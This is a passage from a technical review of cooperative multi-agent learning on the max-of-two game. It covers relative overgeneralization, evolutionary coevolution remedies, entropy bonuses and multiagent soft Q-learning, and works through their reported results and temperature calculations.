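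Mazumdar and colleagues also construct games in which gradient learners settle at a point that is not even a local Nash equilibrium. In one, agent 1's cost is x² + 2xy and agent 2's is −y²/2 − 2xy. At (0, 0), agent 2 would lower its cost by moving in either direction. If it moves to y = 0.1, agent 1 lowers its own cost by moving toward x = −0.1, and once it gets there, agent 2 lowers its cost by moving back toward 0. The pair ends at (0, 0) because agent 1's response keeps cancelling agent 2's improvement. With more freedom in the costs, gradient learning in a three-player game can reproduce the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos.

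One of several corrections for such rotation is *symplectic gradient adjustment*, described in *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019). The method takes the matrix of rates at which each agent's slope changes with each action, and splits it into a symmetric part, which behaves like a potential game, and an antisymmetric part, which causes the rotation. It then uses only the antisymmetric part to bend the agents' path toward a stable point. In a common-reward game, agent 1's slope changes with a2 at the same rate as agent 2's slope changes with a1, so the antisymmetric part is zero and the correction does nothing.

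An earlier method, *consensus optimisation*, uses the whole matrix. On the broad hill of the max-of-two game, it multiplies the gradient by a constant greater than 1, so the agents reach the lower peak in fewer steps. Letcher and colleagues also give a common-reward example in which two agents converge to the joint action where their shared cost is highest, unless the correction is weak enough.

Sidahmed and Chavdarova (2024), in *Addressing Rotational Learning Dynamics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, apply two other corrections to methods such as MADDPG. *Extragradient* takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, and applies it from the original point. *Lookahead*, as they use the term, runs an ordinary optimiser for several steps and then moves the parameters part of the way back toward a saved copy. They report better convergence in rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies,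 where the players' interests are opposed, and better teamwork among the predators in a pursuit game.

Neither extragradient nor lookahead changes where the agents end up in the max-of-two game. From (0, 0), extragradient's trial step lands at (−0.09, −0.09), where the gradient still points toward (−5, −5). Lookahead moves the agents back along the straight line they took, which lies entirely in the lower peak's basin. Sidahmed and Chavdarova note that an actor and its critic have different objectives even with only one agent, so MADDPG's training may involve some rotation in a common-reward game too. Removing that rotation could steady training, but the lower peak would still be a local maximum.

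### A corner that attracts softmax learners

Agents that choose between a few discrete actions can also end at a poor local optimum, even if they explore every action and know their exact gradients. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, which studies networks of agents that see only their neighbourhoods. They begin with a matching game like the earlier two-action example, in which the team gets 2 if both agents choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b* and 0 otherwise. The tipping point is now 1/3, so if both agents play *a* less often than that, they move to the corner where they always play *b* and get 1 instead of 2. Plain gradient ascent on the two probabilities ends at this corner from 2/9 of all starting policies, so the better corner still has the larger basin.

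A central controller can choose any probability distribution over the four joint actions. Its expected reward is twice the probability of (a, a) plus the probability of (b, b), which is linear in those probabilities and so has no lower local peak. The second peak appears because two agents choosing independently can't produce every such distribution. For instance, they can't play (a, a) half the time and (b, b) the other half without also producing mismatches.

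This centralisation differs from that of the max-of-two game's controller, which adjusted a single pair of numbers. If that controller could shift probability freely among all joint actions in the square, its objective would also be linear, with no lower peak to stop at.

An appendix to the paper gives an example that fits the network setting, where each agent's reward depends only on its own state and action. Each of the two agents is in state A, B or C, and its action matters only in state A.

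- In A, action b earns 1 and leaves the agent in A with probability 0.99. Action a earns nothing and takes the agent to B with probability 0.99. In both cases, the other outcome has probability 0.01.
- In B, the agent earns nothing. If its partner is also in B, it moves to C with probability 0.9 and back to A with probability 0.1. If its partner is elsewhere, it stays in B with probability 0.9 and returns to A with probability 0.1.
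- In C, the agent earns 10 per step. It stays with probability 0.1 and returns to A with probability 0.9.

The agents' objective is to maximise the team's average reward per step. If both always play a in state A, they keep meeting in B and moving on to C, and average 6.18. If both always play b, they average 1.87.

Each agent has a *softmax* policy, which gives every action an adjustable score and plays each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Let p1 and p2 be the agents' probabilities of playing a in state A. Zhang and colleagues prove that if both probabilities start close enough to 0, exact policy gradient drives them to 0, although playing a would more than triple the team's reward.

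The proof starts from the slopes at (0, 0), which are about −4.69 for each agent. Since the slopes change continuously, they are also negative in some small square where p1 and p2 lie between 0 and δ. In this square, the gradient lowers the score of a and raises the score of b, so both probabilities fall and the pair stays in the square. Since each probability keeps falling but can't go below 0, it must approach a limit. If that limit were above 0, the gap between the scores would keep widening at a rate that stays above some positive number, and the probability would eventually fall below the limit, which is a contradiction. The limit is therefore 0.

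The slopes are negative because an agent that tries a alone gives up its safe reward of 1 and waits in B for a partner that rarely comes. When p1 and p2 are small, this loss grows in proportion to each of them, while the gain from both agents trying a grows with the product p1p2, which is only 0.0001 when both are 0.01. The proof shows that the bad corner attracts nearby policies, but it gives no value for δ, so it doesn't show how many starting policies end there.

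The max-of-two game has a similar but more severe obstacle. Near the corner in Zhang and colleagues' example, the agents occasionally try action a together and collect the large reward, but too rarely to change the direction of the gradient. Near (0, 0) in the max-of-two game, small joint changes never reach the narrow hill.

### Entropy as a remedy

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to reward randomness by maximizing J + ιH, where J is the team's average reward, H is the agents' total entropy and ι is the weight on entropy. *Entropy* measures how spread out a policy is. It is zero when the agent always plays the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. Entropy is a concave function of the action probabilities, so it curves downward in every direction. If ι is large enough to outweigh any upward curvature in J, the sum is also concave and has only one peak. Gradient learners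 then reach that peak from any start the theorem covers, to within an error caused by imperfect critics and limited views of the network.

The theorem requires every action's probability to stay above some fixed minimum throughout training, and ι to exceed a bound that depends on the curvature of J. It guarantees the best value of J + ιH, which may not be the best value of J. The authors accordingly call entropy "a remedy rather than a universal fix". In numerical tests on networks of up to 64 simulated maintenance units, they vary how much of the network each critic covers and how many features it uses, but not the entropy weight.

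In the matching game, direct calculation shows that the objective is concave when the weight ι is above 0.75. At 0.75, the single peak has both agents playing action a about 91 per cent of the time, for an expected reward of 1.66 out of a possible 2. A smaller weight is enough to remove the inferior peak, which disappears at about 0.32. At 0.33, the agents play a 99.8 per cent of the time and their expected reward is 1.99. If ι then dropped to zero, ordinary gradient ascent would raise the expected reward to 2, though the theorem doesn't cover a weight that changes during training.

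The theorem doesn't cover the max-of-two game either, because it requires a finite set of actions. But a large entropy bonus would make each agent's policy nearly uniform, and the averages above suggest that the effect would depend on the range of actions. With actions between −10 and 10, the best reply to a nearly uniform partner is around 4, so the bonus should help two separate learners find the higher peak. With actions between −20 and 20, the best reply is −5, so the same bonus would steer them to the lower peak.

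## Experiments with evolving populations

Researchers tested evolving populations on the max-of-two surface about fifteen years before they tested deep reinforcement learning on it. An *evolutionary algorithm* needs no gradient. It gives each candidate solution in a population a score, called its *fitness*, and fills the next generation mostly with slightly altered copies of the high scorers.

In *cooperative coevolution*, each population evolves only one part of the solution. Potter and De Jong proposed the general model in 1994 in *A Cooperative Coevolutionary Approach to Function Optimization*. If the task is to maximise a function of x and y, one population holds values of x and the other holds values of y. Neither an x nor a y has a reward by itself, so the algorithm pairs each x with one or more partners from the other population and combines the resulting rewards into a fitness, for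 example by taking the average or the highest. Otherwise the two populations evolve separately. They resemble two independent learners with a shared reward, except that each holds many actions instead of one current action.

### Wiegand's all-round partners

Wiegand (2003), in *An Analysis of Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithms*, concluded that these algorithms can't be expected to find the best joint solution. The argument starts from an idealised model with infinitely large populations and no mutation. Every individual meets every member of the other population and receives the average reward. Each action's share of its population is then multiplied by its average reward divided by the population's mean reward, so actions with above-average rewards spread.

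In this model, a joint action is a stable resting point whenever its reward is the highest in both its row and its column of the payoff table. Both peaks meet this condition, so populations can settle on the lower one even though the model has no sampling error and no shortage of individuals. According to Wiegand, an ordinary evolutionary algorithm whose individuals are complete solutions cannot get stuck this way under the same assumptions.

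Wiegand gave the name "relative overgeneralization" to the populations' attraction to high average rewards, and the term is now used for learning agents too. In *Cooperative Coevolution and Univariate Estimation of Distribution Algorithms*, Vo and Luke (2009) describe the individuals this attraction favours as "jacks-of-all-trades".

To demonstrate it, the thesis defines a function called MaxOfTwoQuadratics. It credits no earlier source, so the max-of-two game appears to originate there. In the first version, actions are whole numbers from 1 to 8. The higher peak, at (8, 1), is worth 100, and the lower peak, at (1, 8), is worth 75. The reward on the lower hill falls by the squared distance from its peak, and on the higher hill by s1 times the squared distance, so a larger s1 makes the higher hill narrower.

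The table gives the share of joint actions where the higher hill sets the reward, as reported in the thesis. It also gives the average reward, calculated from the formula, for playing the higher peak's action against a partner who chooses actions uniformly at random. Against the same partner, the lower peak's action always averages 57.5.

| s1 | Share of joint actions on the higher hill | Average reward of the higher peak's action |
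|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43.8% | 68.0 |
| 4 | 29.7% | 56.6 |
| 8 | 17.2% | 47.3 |
| 16 | 12.5% | 40.0 |
| 32 | 6.3% | 33.6 |
| 64 | 4.7% | 29.6 |

The ranking of the two actions flips when s1 is about 4, although the heights of both peaks stay the same. When Wiegand ran the model from random starting populations, every run ended at one of the two peaks, and more runs ended at the lower peak as the higher one narrowed.

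The thesis then tests a real algorithm with two populations of 100 individuals, on peaks worth 150 and 140. Each individual's fitness was its average reward with all 100 members of the other population. The thesis compares this with an ordinary evolutionary algorithm that has 200 individuals, each encoding both actions. The two populations did significantly worse at all eight settings, with 50 runs at each. At the narrowest setting (s1 = 256), none of their runs got past the lower peak, while the ordinary algorithm showed no such collapse.

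The gap may be partly due to the limit of 100,000 function evaluations on each algorithm. If every pairing counts as one evaluation, the two populations used at least 10,000 per generation and the ordinary algorithm used 200, so the two populations ran for about 10 generations and the ordinary algorithm for about 500. The infinite-population model doesn't depend on any such limit, so it is better evidence that averaging causes the failure.

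Wiegand also describes another problem, *loss of gradient*, in which one population loses its variety before the other does. The population that still varies then searches only the slice of the surface fixed by the one that has converged. If that population converged at the lower peak, the slice contains only one smooth hill.

One remedy is to slow the spread of successful individuals. Wiegand placed two populations of 49 on matching 7 × 7 grids and let individuals pair and compete only within neighbourhoods of nine. On a variant of the surface whose higher hill is narrower in one direction than in the other, the best rewards improved significantly at every setting. Fitness was still an average, so preserving variety apparently helped even without a change in scoring. But each individual needed nine pairings instead of 100, so the same total number of pairings would have allowed many more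 generations.

### Rewarding the best case

A more direct remedy changes the fitness itself:

fitness = (1 − δ) × reward with actual partners + δ × reward with the ideal partner.

The *ideal partner* is the partner action that gives an individual its highest possible reward, and δ is a number between 0 and 1. At δ = 0, the method is ordinary coevolution. At δ = 1, each population searches for the action with the highest possible reward, without any influence from the other population. In the infinite-population model, this search leads to the higher peak.

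A real algorithm has no access to the ideal partner, so Panait, Wiegand and Luke estimated it from the history of the run in *Improving Coevolutionary Search for Optimal Multiagent Behaviors* (2003). After experiments in three problem domains, they concluded that biasing can lead to better results in some multi-agent problems. Wiegand calls their estimation method relatively naive, but notes that it still improved on unaltered coevolution.

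The follow-up a year later set aside the problem of estimation. On a surface given by a formula, the ideal partner is easy to calculate, so Panait and colleagues could ask how much the choice of δ matters when the estimate is perfect. Their version of the game has actions between 0 and 1, and each hill has the form

H [1 − 16(x − X)²/S − 16(y − Y)²/S],

where H is the height, (X, Y) the location and S the width. By default the lower hill has a height of 50, a width of 1.6 and its peak at (1/4, 1/4). The higher one has a height of 150, a width of 1/32 and its peak at (3/4, 3/4).

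This higher hill is far narrower than the one in the version used since 2018. It is on top only inside a disc with a radius of 0.068, which covers 1.45 per cent of the square. (Exact gradient ascent would do slightly better, reaching the higher peak from 5.7 per cent of starting points, because paths from the corner behind the disc run into it on their way to the lower peak.)

The averages differ even more. Against a partner who picks uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the lower peak's action, 1/4, averages −22.9. The higher peak's action, 3/4, averages −116.2 because it scores well only when the partner's action falls in a strip about 0.14 wide. This is relative overgeneralization in the strict sense. In the 2018 version with its standard action range, a uniformly random partner favours the higher peak's action instead. The later coefficients therefore changed the difficulty from misleading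 averages to a local search that starts on the wrong side of a valley.

### Why small changes in δ had large effects

Each population in the 2004 experiments had 32 individuals and evolved for 50 generations. Mutation added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. Every individual met two partners, the previous generation's best and one chosen at random, and kept the better of the two rewards. This penalizes poor matches less than averaging the rewards would, but it doesn't reverse the ranking. With two uniformly random partners, the expected better reward is about 20 for action 1/4 and −62 for action 3/4.

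Panait and colleagues raised δ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with 250 runs at each point. When they varied the height of the higher peak, fewer than 10 per cent of runs found it at low δ and more than 90 per cent at high δ. Between these extremes, a small change in δ could move the success rate by 70 to 80 percentage points, and this jump came at a different δ for each height. Moving the higher peak also changed the δ at which the jump came. Changing the peak's width mattered mainly at low δ. The jump stayed at roughly the same δ, though it was more gradual for wider peaks.

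A short calculation explains this pattern. Suppose both populations have settled on the lower peak, and one individual plays the higher peak's action. It loses reward L with its actual partners, but its best case is better by G, the difference in height between the peaks. It has the higher fitness if δG exceeds (1 − δ)L, that is, if δ is above L/(L + G). The table gives this threshold for the heights and some of the locations in the study. When the peaks are closer in one coordinate, L is the loss for the agent that loses less by switching, because its partner can follow once it has moved.

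| Higher peak | L | G | Break-even δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 75 at (3/4, 3/4) | 125 | 25 | 0.83 |
| Worth 150 at (3/4, 3/4), the default | 125 | 100 | 0.56 |
| Worth 300 at (3/4, 3/4) | 125 | 250 | 0.33 |
| Worth 150 at (3/4, 1/2) | 31 | 100 | 0.24 |
| Worth 150 at (3/4, 3/8) | 8 | 100 | 0.07 |

Width doesn't appear in the formula, which fits the finding that changing the width hardly moved the jump. If the higher peak is at (3/4, 1/4), L is zero and the first agent can reach that peak alone, so the lower peak is no longer an equilibrium.

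The calculation also shows that δ is hard to choose in practice. A good value depends on how much higher the better peak is and how much a failed attempt would lose, and someone who already knew both would have little need for the algorithm.

Increasing the population from 8 to 512 individuals did not make the jump less abrupt. Very small populations often failed even at high δ, probably because many started without an action whose best case is above 50. Such an action must lie within 0.036 of 3/4, and a random population of 8 contains one 45 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for a population of 32. Extra random partners improved results at low δ but made no difference at high δ, where fitness depends mostly on the ideal partner.

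Panait and colleagues suspected that adding the two rewards together caused the abruptness, so their probabilistic alternative gives each individual two separate scores, one with its actual partners and one with its ideal partner. Each comparison during selection uses the ideal score with probability δ and the actual score otherwise. (The paper gives these probabilities the other way round, presumably by mistake.) The sudden jumps disappeared in all the repeated experiments.

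The improvement makes sense because a comparison depends only on which score is larger. When both populations have settled on the lower peak, an individual that plays 3/4 beats one that plays 1/4 with probability δ, whether the higher peak is worth 75 or 300. *Biasing Coevolutionary Search for Optimal Multiagent Behaviors* (Panait, Luke and Wiegand, 2006), the journal version of this work, also reports a form of biasing that is robust to its settings and that estimates the best possible reward, as any practical version must.

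### Trying more partners

An algorithm can also approximate the best case by trying several partners and keeping the highest reward. *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning* (Panait, Sullivan and Luke, 2013; edited from a 2005 report) tested this on another pair of quadratic hills. The peaks are worth 950 and 1,050, and the hill with the higher peak gives the larger value in about 12.6 per cent of the square. With a partner who acts uniformly at random, the lower peak's action still earns more on average, but only by 877 to 846.

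Every method had 17,600 evaluations, so more partners meant fewer generations. The table shows the mean final reward over 250 runs. The last column is an estimate that assumes every run finished exactly on one of the two peaks. The reported standard deviations fit that assumption closely.

| Partners per generation | Mean final reward | Implied share on the higher peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 960.3 | 10% |
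| 2 | 989.2 | 39% |
| 5 | 1,031.0 | 81% |
| 10 | 1,042.0 | 92% |
| 10 for five generations, then 2 | 1,047.1 | 97% |

The schedule in the last row did significantly better than any fixed number of partners. Extra partners reveal more of the surface early on, when they are varied, but are mostly wasted once the other population has converged and its members are nearly identical. The researchers acknowledge that they chose this schedule ad hoc, and that they used the same partners for a whole population in each generation, which limits exploration.

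Theory supports the approach under certain conditions. Vo and Luke summarise two earlier proofs for infinite populations with tournament selection. If fitness is the best reward over all possible partners, the populations converge to the optimum, provided it is unique. If fitness is the best reward over N random partners, a large enough N keeps the probability of failure below any chosen level. *Theoretical Convergence Guarantees for Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithms* (2010) develops an extended model and concludes that coevolution finds the global optimum "if properly set and if given enough resources".

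The number of partners needed depends on the surface. In the 2013 report's game, if an individual already plays the higher peak's action, ten partners drawn uniformly at random have a 90 per cent chance of including one that raises its reward above the lower peak's. With the 2004 defaults, it needs 31 partners for the same chance. Panait, Wiegand and Luke found in *A Visual Demonstration of Convergence Properties of Cooperative Coevolution* that more partners and best-case biasing both make reaching the optimum more likely, but help little from some initial populations.

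The 2010 result therefore doesn't overturn the 2003 finding, which concerned average rewards. *Novelty Driven Cooperative Coevolution* cites the later work and still describes these algorithms as tending toward stable states, optimal or not. Wiegand and Potter argue in *Robustness in Cooperative Coevolution* that a preference for all-round partners can sometimes be useful, because it can produce team members that keep performing well when their teammates change.

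### From populations to gradient learners

The evolutionary results carry over most directly to learners that keep a value or a probability for every action. *Theoretical Advantages of Lenient Learners* (Panait, Tuyls and Luke, 2008) models cooperative coevolution and multi-agent Q-learning with the same family of equations, in which an action's share grows or shrinks according to how well it does against the partner's current mix of actions. For such learners, the thesis's finding about averages is a good guide to what will go wrong, and the best-case remedy is a natural one to try.

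A learner like MADDPG, whose policy in this game is a single number, is further away, as the effect of merging the two agents suggests. In the thesis, an algorithm that evolved complete pairs did much better than two separate populations, because selection can keep a good pair together once it appears. Merging doesn't help two gradient learners, because a controller that adjusts a single pair has no other pair to compare it with.

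The best-case remedy also depends on such comparisons. In the standard version of the game, actions between 1.84 and 8.16, which make up 32 per cent of the range, have a best-case reward above 0, the maximum reward at the lower peak. A random population of 32 is almost certain to include several of these actions, and biased selection would favour them. A gradient learner follows only the slope at its current action. At 0 that slope is −0.89 whatever its partner plays, so two gradient learners that start there go to the lower peak at every value of δ.

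## Experiments with soft Q-learning over joint actions

*Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* proposes an algorithm of the same name that gives gradient learners a range of actions closer to an evolving population's. Each agent learns a probability distribution over joint actions, which starts broad and narrows until almost all the probability is on one pair of actions.

### Maximum-entropy learning

The algorithm extends soft Q-learning, which Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017) developed for single agents in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*. Soft Q-learning is a form of *maximum-entropy* reinforcement learning, in which an agent maximises its expected reward plus the entropy of its policy multiplied by a *temperature* α. Zhang and colleagues' remedy for networked agents also adds an entropy bonus, but it gives each agent a separate policy, whereas this algorithm uses a single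 distribution over both agents' actions.

Let π be a probability density over joint actions a = (a1, a2), and H(π) its entropy. In a one-step game, the objective can be rewritten as

E[r(a)] + αH(π) = V − α KL(π ‖ π\*),

where

- V = α log ∫ exp(r(a)/α) da
- π\*(a) = exp((r(a) − V)/α).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π is from π\*. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, so π\* is the best policy. KL is also convex in π, so even with the entropy bonus, a controller that can reshape π freely cannot get stuck on a lower peak.

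The number V is the *soft value*. As α approaches 0, V approaches the highest reward available and π\* concentrates on the joint action that earns it. At a very high α, π\* is nearly uniform.

In games with several steps, the joint value Q(s, a) replaces r. It equals the immediate reward plus γV, where γ is a discount factor below 1 and V is the soft value of the next state. Soft Q-learning trains a critic network to satisfy this equation. The max-of-two game has only one state, so γV is the same for every joint action and cancels out of the policy, which is then proportional to exp(r/α).

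### Drawing actions from the policy

A critic makes it easy to calculate exp(Q/α) for any given joint action, but drawing actions with those probabilities is hard when actions are continuous. Haarnoja and colleagues train a second network, the *sampler*, to turn random noise into actions with approximately the right distribution. Its training signal comes from *Stein variational gradient descent*, which takes a batch of sampled actions (32 in most of their experiments) and moves each action a in the direction

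average over samples b of [κ(b, a) ∇Q(b) + α ∇κ(b, a)].

Here κ(b, a) is 1 when b and a are equal and falls toward 0 as they move apart, and its gradient is taken with respect to b. The first term moves a uphill, following the slope at a and at nearby samples. The second term pushes a away from its neighbours, which stops all the samples from gathering at the same peak.

With only one sample, κ is 1 and the push disappears, so the update becomes plain gradient ascent on Q. Haarnoja and colleagues point out that without κ their update would match that of deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), the single-agent method that MADDPG extends.

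Their tests compared soft Q-learning with DDPG on tasks with several attractive options. In one, a point on a plane could move to any of four equally good goals. Soft Q-learning learned to visit all four, while DDPG committed to one at random. In another, a simulated snake earned reward for swimming either forward or backward, with a larger reward for crossing a finish line ahead. The snake eventually swam forward in every soft Q-learning run, but it swam backward in 20 per cent of the DDPG runs. In a maze with one blocked passage, soft Q-learning found the open one in every run, while DDPG found it in 60 per cent. None of these tasks had a second agent, so single-agent learners can also commit early to a poor option.

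### From one agent to two

*Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* starts from what agents would do with a finite table of accurate joint values. They would look up the highest entry, and each would play its own part of that joint action. The algorithm imitates this lookup for continuous actions:

1. Each agent's sampler takes that agent's own observation and produces a complete joint action.
2. The agent plays its own part and discards the rest, which is only a proposal for what its partner should do.
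3. A shared replay buffer stores the joint action that the agents actually played, along with the reward.
4. A centralised critic learns soft values of joint actions from the buffer.
5. Stein variational gradient descent moves each sampler toward the distribution exp(Q/α).
6. After a long period at a high temperature, α drops quickly, so that each sampler settles on one joint action.

Unlike in MADDPG, each agent follows the critic's gradient with respect to both agents' actions. It can therefore improve its estimate of the best joint action, even though it controls only its own action.

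The second step lowers the average reward while the policies are still broad. Suppose each agent's sampler produces (5, 5) half the time and (−5, −5) otherwise. If both agents used the same random draw, their average reward would be 5. If they drew separately, their actions would mismatch in half of the rounds and their average reward would be about −1.9. Agents can avoid this loss only by sharing the random draw or by lowering the temperature until both samplers produce the same joint action.

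### How temperature moves probability between the hills

At any temperature, the single most probable joint action is (5, 5). But a hill's share of the probability depends on its width as well as its height. Ignoring the action limits and the overlap between the hills, integrating exp(r/α) gives 11.25πα for the broad hill and exp(10/α)πα for the narrow one. (These are ordinary Gaussian integrals, and π here is the number.) The ratio of probability on the higher peak's hill to probability on the lower peak's hill is therefore

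exp(10/α)/11.25.

The divisor 11.25 is the factor by which the narrow hill is steeper. The two hills have equal probability when the temperature α is 10/ln 11.25, or about 4.1. The broad hill has more probability than the narrow one above that temperature and less below it.

The 2018 experiment multiplied all rewards by 0.1, which affects the policy in the same way as multiplying the temperature by 10. Its starting value of α = 1 therefore acts like a temperature of 10 on the original reward. The table converts several values of α in this way and gives the share of probability on the higher peak's hill, with and without the standard limits of −10 and 10. The shares with limits come from numerical integration over the square.

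| α in the experiment | Equivalent temperature on the original reward | Higher hill's share, no limits | Higher hill's share, actions from −10 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 19% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 40% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 71% | 76% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 93% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The limits cut off more of the broad hill than of the narrow one, which favors the higher peak and raises the break-even temperature to just under 5. In both cases, agents with an exact policy would begin with most of their probability around the lower peak, and cooling would move most of it to the higher one. Most of this shift happens between α = 1 and α = 0.2, although the experiment continued down to 0.001. At 0.001, an agent's action would typically be within about 0.07 of 5.

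A high temperature is still useful even though it favours the lower hill. With 31 per cent of the probability on the higher hill, the agents would visit it often enough for the critic to learn its value. A policy with a low temperature from the start would need an accurate critic to find the higher peak, but the critic would get little data from there.

### The 72 per cent result

*Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* compares its algorithm with MADDPG over 50 runs. Each run lasted 150 epochs of 100 steps, or 15,000 joint actions, and training began once the replay buffer held 1,000 samples. The networks had two hidden layers of 100 units, and both algorithms used the scaled reward. For soft Q-learning, α stayed at 1 until epoch 100 and then fell to 0.001 over 15 epochs.

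The agents also received different observations, to imitate tasks in which each agent sees only part of the situation. Agent 1 always saw a 0, agent 2 always saw a 1, and the critic saw both. These observations were constant, so they carried no information about which action to choose.

Soft Q-learning converged to the higher peak in 36 of 50 runs (72 per cent), and MADDPG in none of 50. The soft Q-learning result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 58 to 83 per cent. Chance can't explain the gap to MADDPG, since a method that succeeded even 10 per cent of the time would fail every run in only about one in 200 sets of 50 runs. The average reward of the soft Q-learning agents rose soon after cooling began, as the probability calculation predicts.

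It is hard to tell which part of soft Q-learning accounts for its success, because the experiment changed three things from MADDPG at once. The algorithms differed in how widely they explored, in the search over joint actions, and in the cooling period.

Exploration alone might explain much of the gap. The researchers used the original papers' defaults for most settings. Haarnoja and colleagues gave both DDPG and soft Q-learning the same extra exploration noise, which drifts around zero with a long-run standard deviation of about 0.57. If MADDPG had this noise in the standard game's units, two agents at (0, 0) would land on the narrow hill less than once in a million steps, and their critic would probably never be trained on rewards from it. If the noise instead applied to actions rescaled to between −1 and 1, it would be ten times wider in the game's units, and the buffer would contain plenty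 of joint actions from the narrow hill. MADDPG's failures would then be due to its local search. The paper gives neither the action range nor the scale of the noise.

A maximum-entropy objective without the joint search probably isn't enough to reach the higher peak. Wei, Wicke and Luke (2019), in *Multiagent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out that if MADDPG's separate policies are combined with that objective, each agent's target still depends on values averaged over its partner's stored actions, as in ordinary MADDPG. Running this hybrid on the max-of-two game, with the same temperatures and cooling, would have shown how much the joint search contributes. Giving MADDPG a long period of uniformly random play would have tested the effect of exploration.

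Random search is a stronger baseline here than MADDPG. The best of 1,000 joint actions drawn uniformly at random from the standard square would typically have a reward of about 9.9, and the buffer already held that many samples before training began. The 72 per cent result is therefore evidence that a gradient-trained policy can escape the lower peak, but not that soft Q-learning finds the higher one efficiently.

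### Possible causes of the failures

An exact policy at the final temperature would put almost all its probability on the higher peak, so the approximations must have caused the 14 failed runs. The paper doesn't examine these runs individually or report where they ended. The agents may have reached the lower peak together, or their samplers may have settled on different peaks, in which case their mismatched actions would earn −8.89.

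The sampler may be one reason the learner settles on the lower peak. It moves samples uphill and pushes them apart, so a sample at the lower peak cannot jump directly to the higher one. As α falls, the push between samples weakens and the uphill movement dominates. Samples at the two peaks are 14.1 units apart, too far to affect each other noticeably through κ. The samples share a network, so an update for one can shift the others, but not necessarily toward the higher peak.

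If the temperature falls faster than the sampler can adjust, the split of probability between the hills could stop changing before cooling ends. An exact policy puts 72 per cent of its probability on the higher hill at a temperature of about 3, or α = 0.3 in the experiment. That figure is consistent with the split getting stuck during cooling, but this is weak evidence, because almost any success rate would match an exact policy at some temperature during cooling.

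The shape of the cooling curve would matter too. If α fell by the same factor in each epoch, it would pass 0.3 after about 260 steps. If it fell in a straight line, it would take about 1,050 steps. The 2018 paper doesn't give the shape. Haarnoja and colleagues lowered α by the same factor each epoch when adapting already trained policies to new tasks, and also reduced the number of fixed noise inputs to one, which makes the final policy deterministic. Their cooling lasted 20 epochs, apparently of 10,000 steps each, compared with 1,500 steps in total for the max-of-two game. Their tasks were far more complicated, but the comparison suggests slower cooling was an obvious thing to try. The 2018 paper leaves other cooling methods to future work.

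Danisa's (2022) master's thesis on this game, *Learning to Coordinate Efficiently through Multiagent Soft Q-Learning*, investigated whether the problem comes from the sampler or from the extension to several agents. Better samplers helped less than hoped. Partner models offered more insight when combined with a term based on mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. These results make the sampler a less likely cause and disagreement between the agents a more likely one, since each agent samples from its own version of the joint policy.

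### More agents

The 2018 paper also acknowledges that the size of the joint action grows with the number of agents. With ten agents, each agent's sampler would have to produce ten numbers, of which the agent would use only one.

A second drawback is that the break-even temperature, at which the two hills are equally probable, falls as agents are added. If each extra agent adds a squared term to both hills, the broad hill is about 3.35 times as wide as the narrow one in every dimension. For n agents, the ratio of the narrow hill's probability to the broad hill's is then exp(10/α)/3.35ⁿ, so the break-even temperature is about 8.3/n.

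| Agents | Break-even temperature | Higher hill's share at a temperature of 10, no limits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.1 | 19% |
| 3 | 2.8 | 7% |
| 5 | 1.7 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.0015% |

With five agents at the original starting temperature, an exact policy would produce a joint action on the narrow hill about once in 160 draws. With ten agents, it would do so about once in 66,000 draws, more than four times the length of an entire run. Starting at a lower temperature would make these joint actions more frequent, but the agents would then explore less while the critic is still inaccurate.

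### Later repetitions

Two 2019 papers used soft Q-learning as a baseline on the same game, and it did much worse than their own algorithms. In *Probabilistic Recursive Reasoning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, it had only a "small chance" of finding the higher peak. In the other paper, Tian and colleagues found that most of their baselines reached only the lower peak, and the only exception they name is not soft Q-learning. Neither paper gives a success rate for soft Q-learning, but both describe it as extremely sensitive to the cooling schedule.

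Shorter training may explain part of the difference. The first paper trained for 350 iterations of 25 steps, or 8,750 joint actions, and Tian and colleagues trained for 200 episodes of 25 steps, or 5,000. The agents in the original 2018 experiment had already played 10,000 joint actions when cooling began. Both repetitions therefore had fewer joint actions for exploration and cooling together than the original used for exploration alone.

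The versions of the algorithm may also have differed. *Probabilistic Recursive Reasoning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* groups soft Q-learning with the independent learning methods, although the 2018 algorithm has a centralised critic. It also reports an "annealing parameter" of 0.5. If this was the temperature and the rewards were unscaled, an exact policy would favour the higher hill by about 43 million to 1, so failures would have to come from poor exploration or an inaccurate sampler. If the rewards were scaled by 0.1, the same temperature would split the probability roughly evenly between the hills. These results show that the original success is fragile, but they aren't a clear failure to reproduce it.

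The original researchers turned to imitation learning for larger problems. In the abstract for an October 2018 doctoral defence, Wei (2018) presents soft Q-learning as a solution for repeated games and imitation learning as the approach for games in which the state changes. Wei and colleagues develop the imitation approach in a 2019 report. A central network learns to distinguish an expert's joint actions from the agents' own, and the agents earn reward for making the two hard to tell apart. This can avoid relative overgeneralization if the demonstrations are good enough, but someone must already know how to coordinate well. In the max-of-two game, the demonstrations would have to show the agents (5, 5).

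## Experiments with agents that model their partners

In soft Q-learning, each agent searches over both agents' actions at once. Other methods split this search in two, with each agent learning a model of its partner and a policy that uses the model's prediction.

In the max-of-two game, an agent can predict its partner accurately and still settle on the lower peak. If the partner plays near 0, the best reply is −5, so an agent that predicts this correctly and plays its best reply will choose −5. It will choose 5 only if it expects the partner to play above the best-reply threshold of 1.32. Near the usual starting point, that expectation is too optimistic, and it comes true only if the partner is also too optimistic about the agent.

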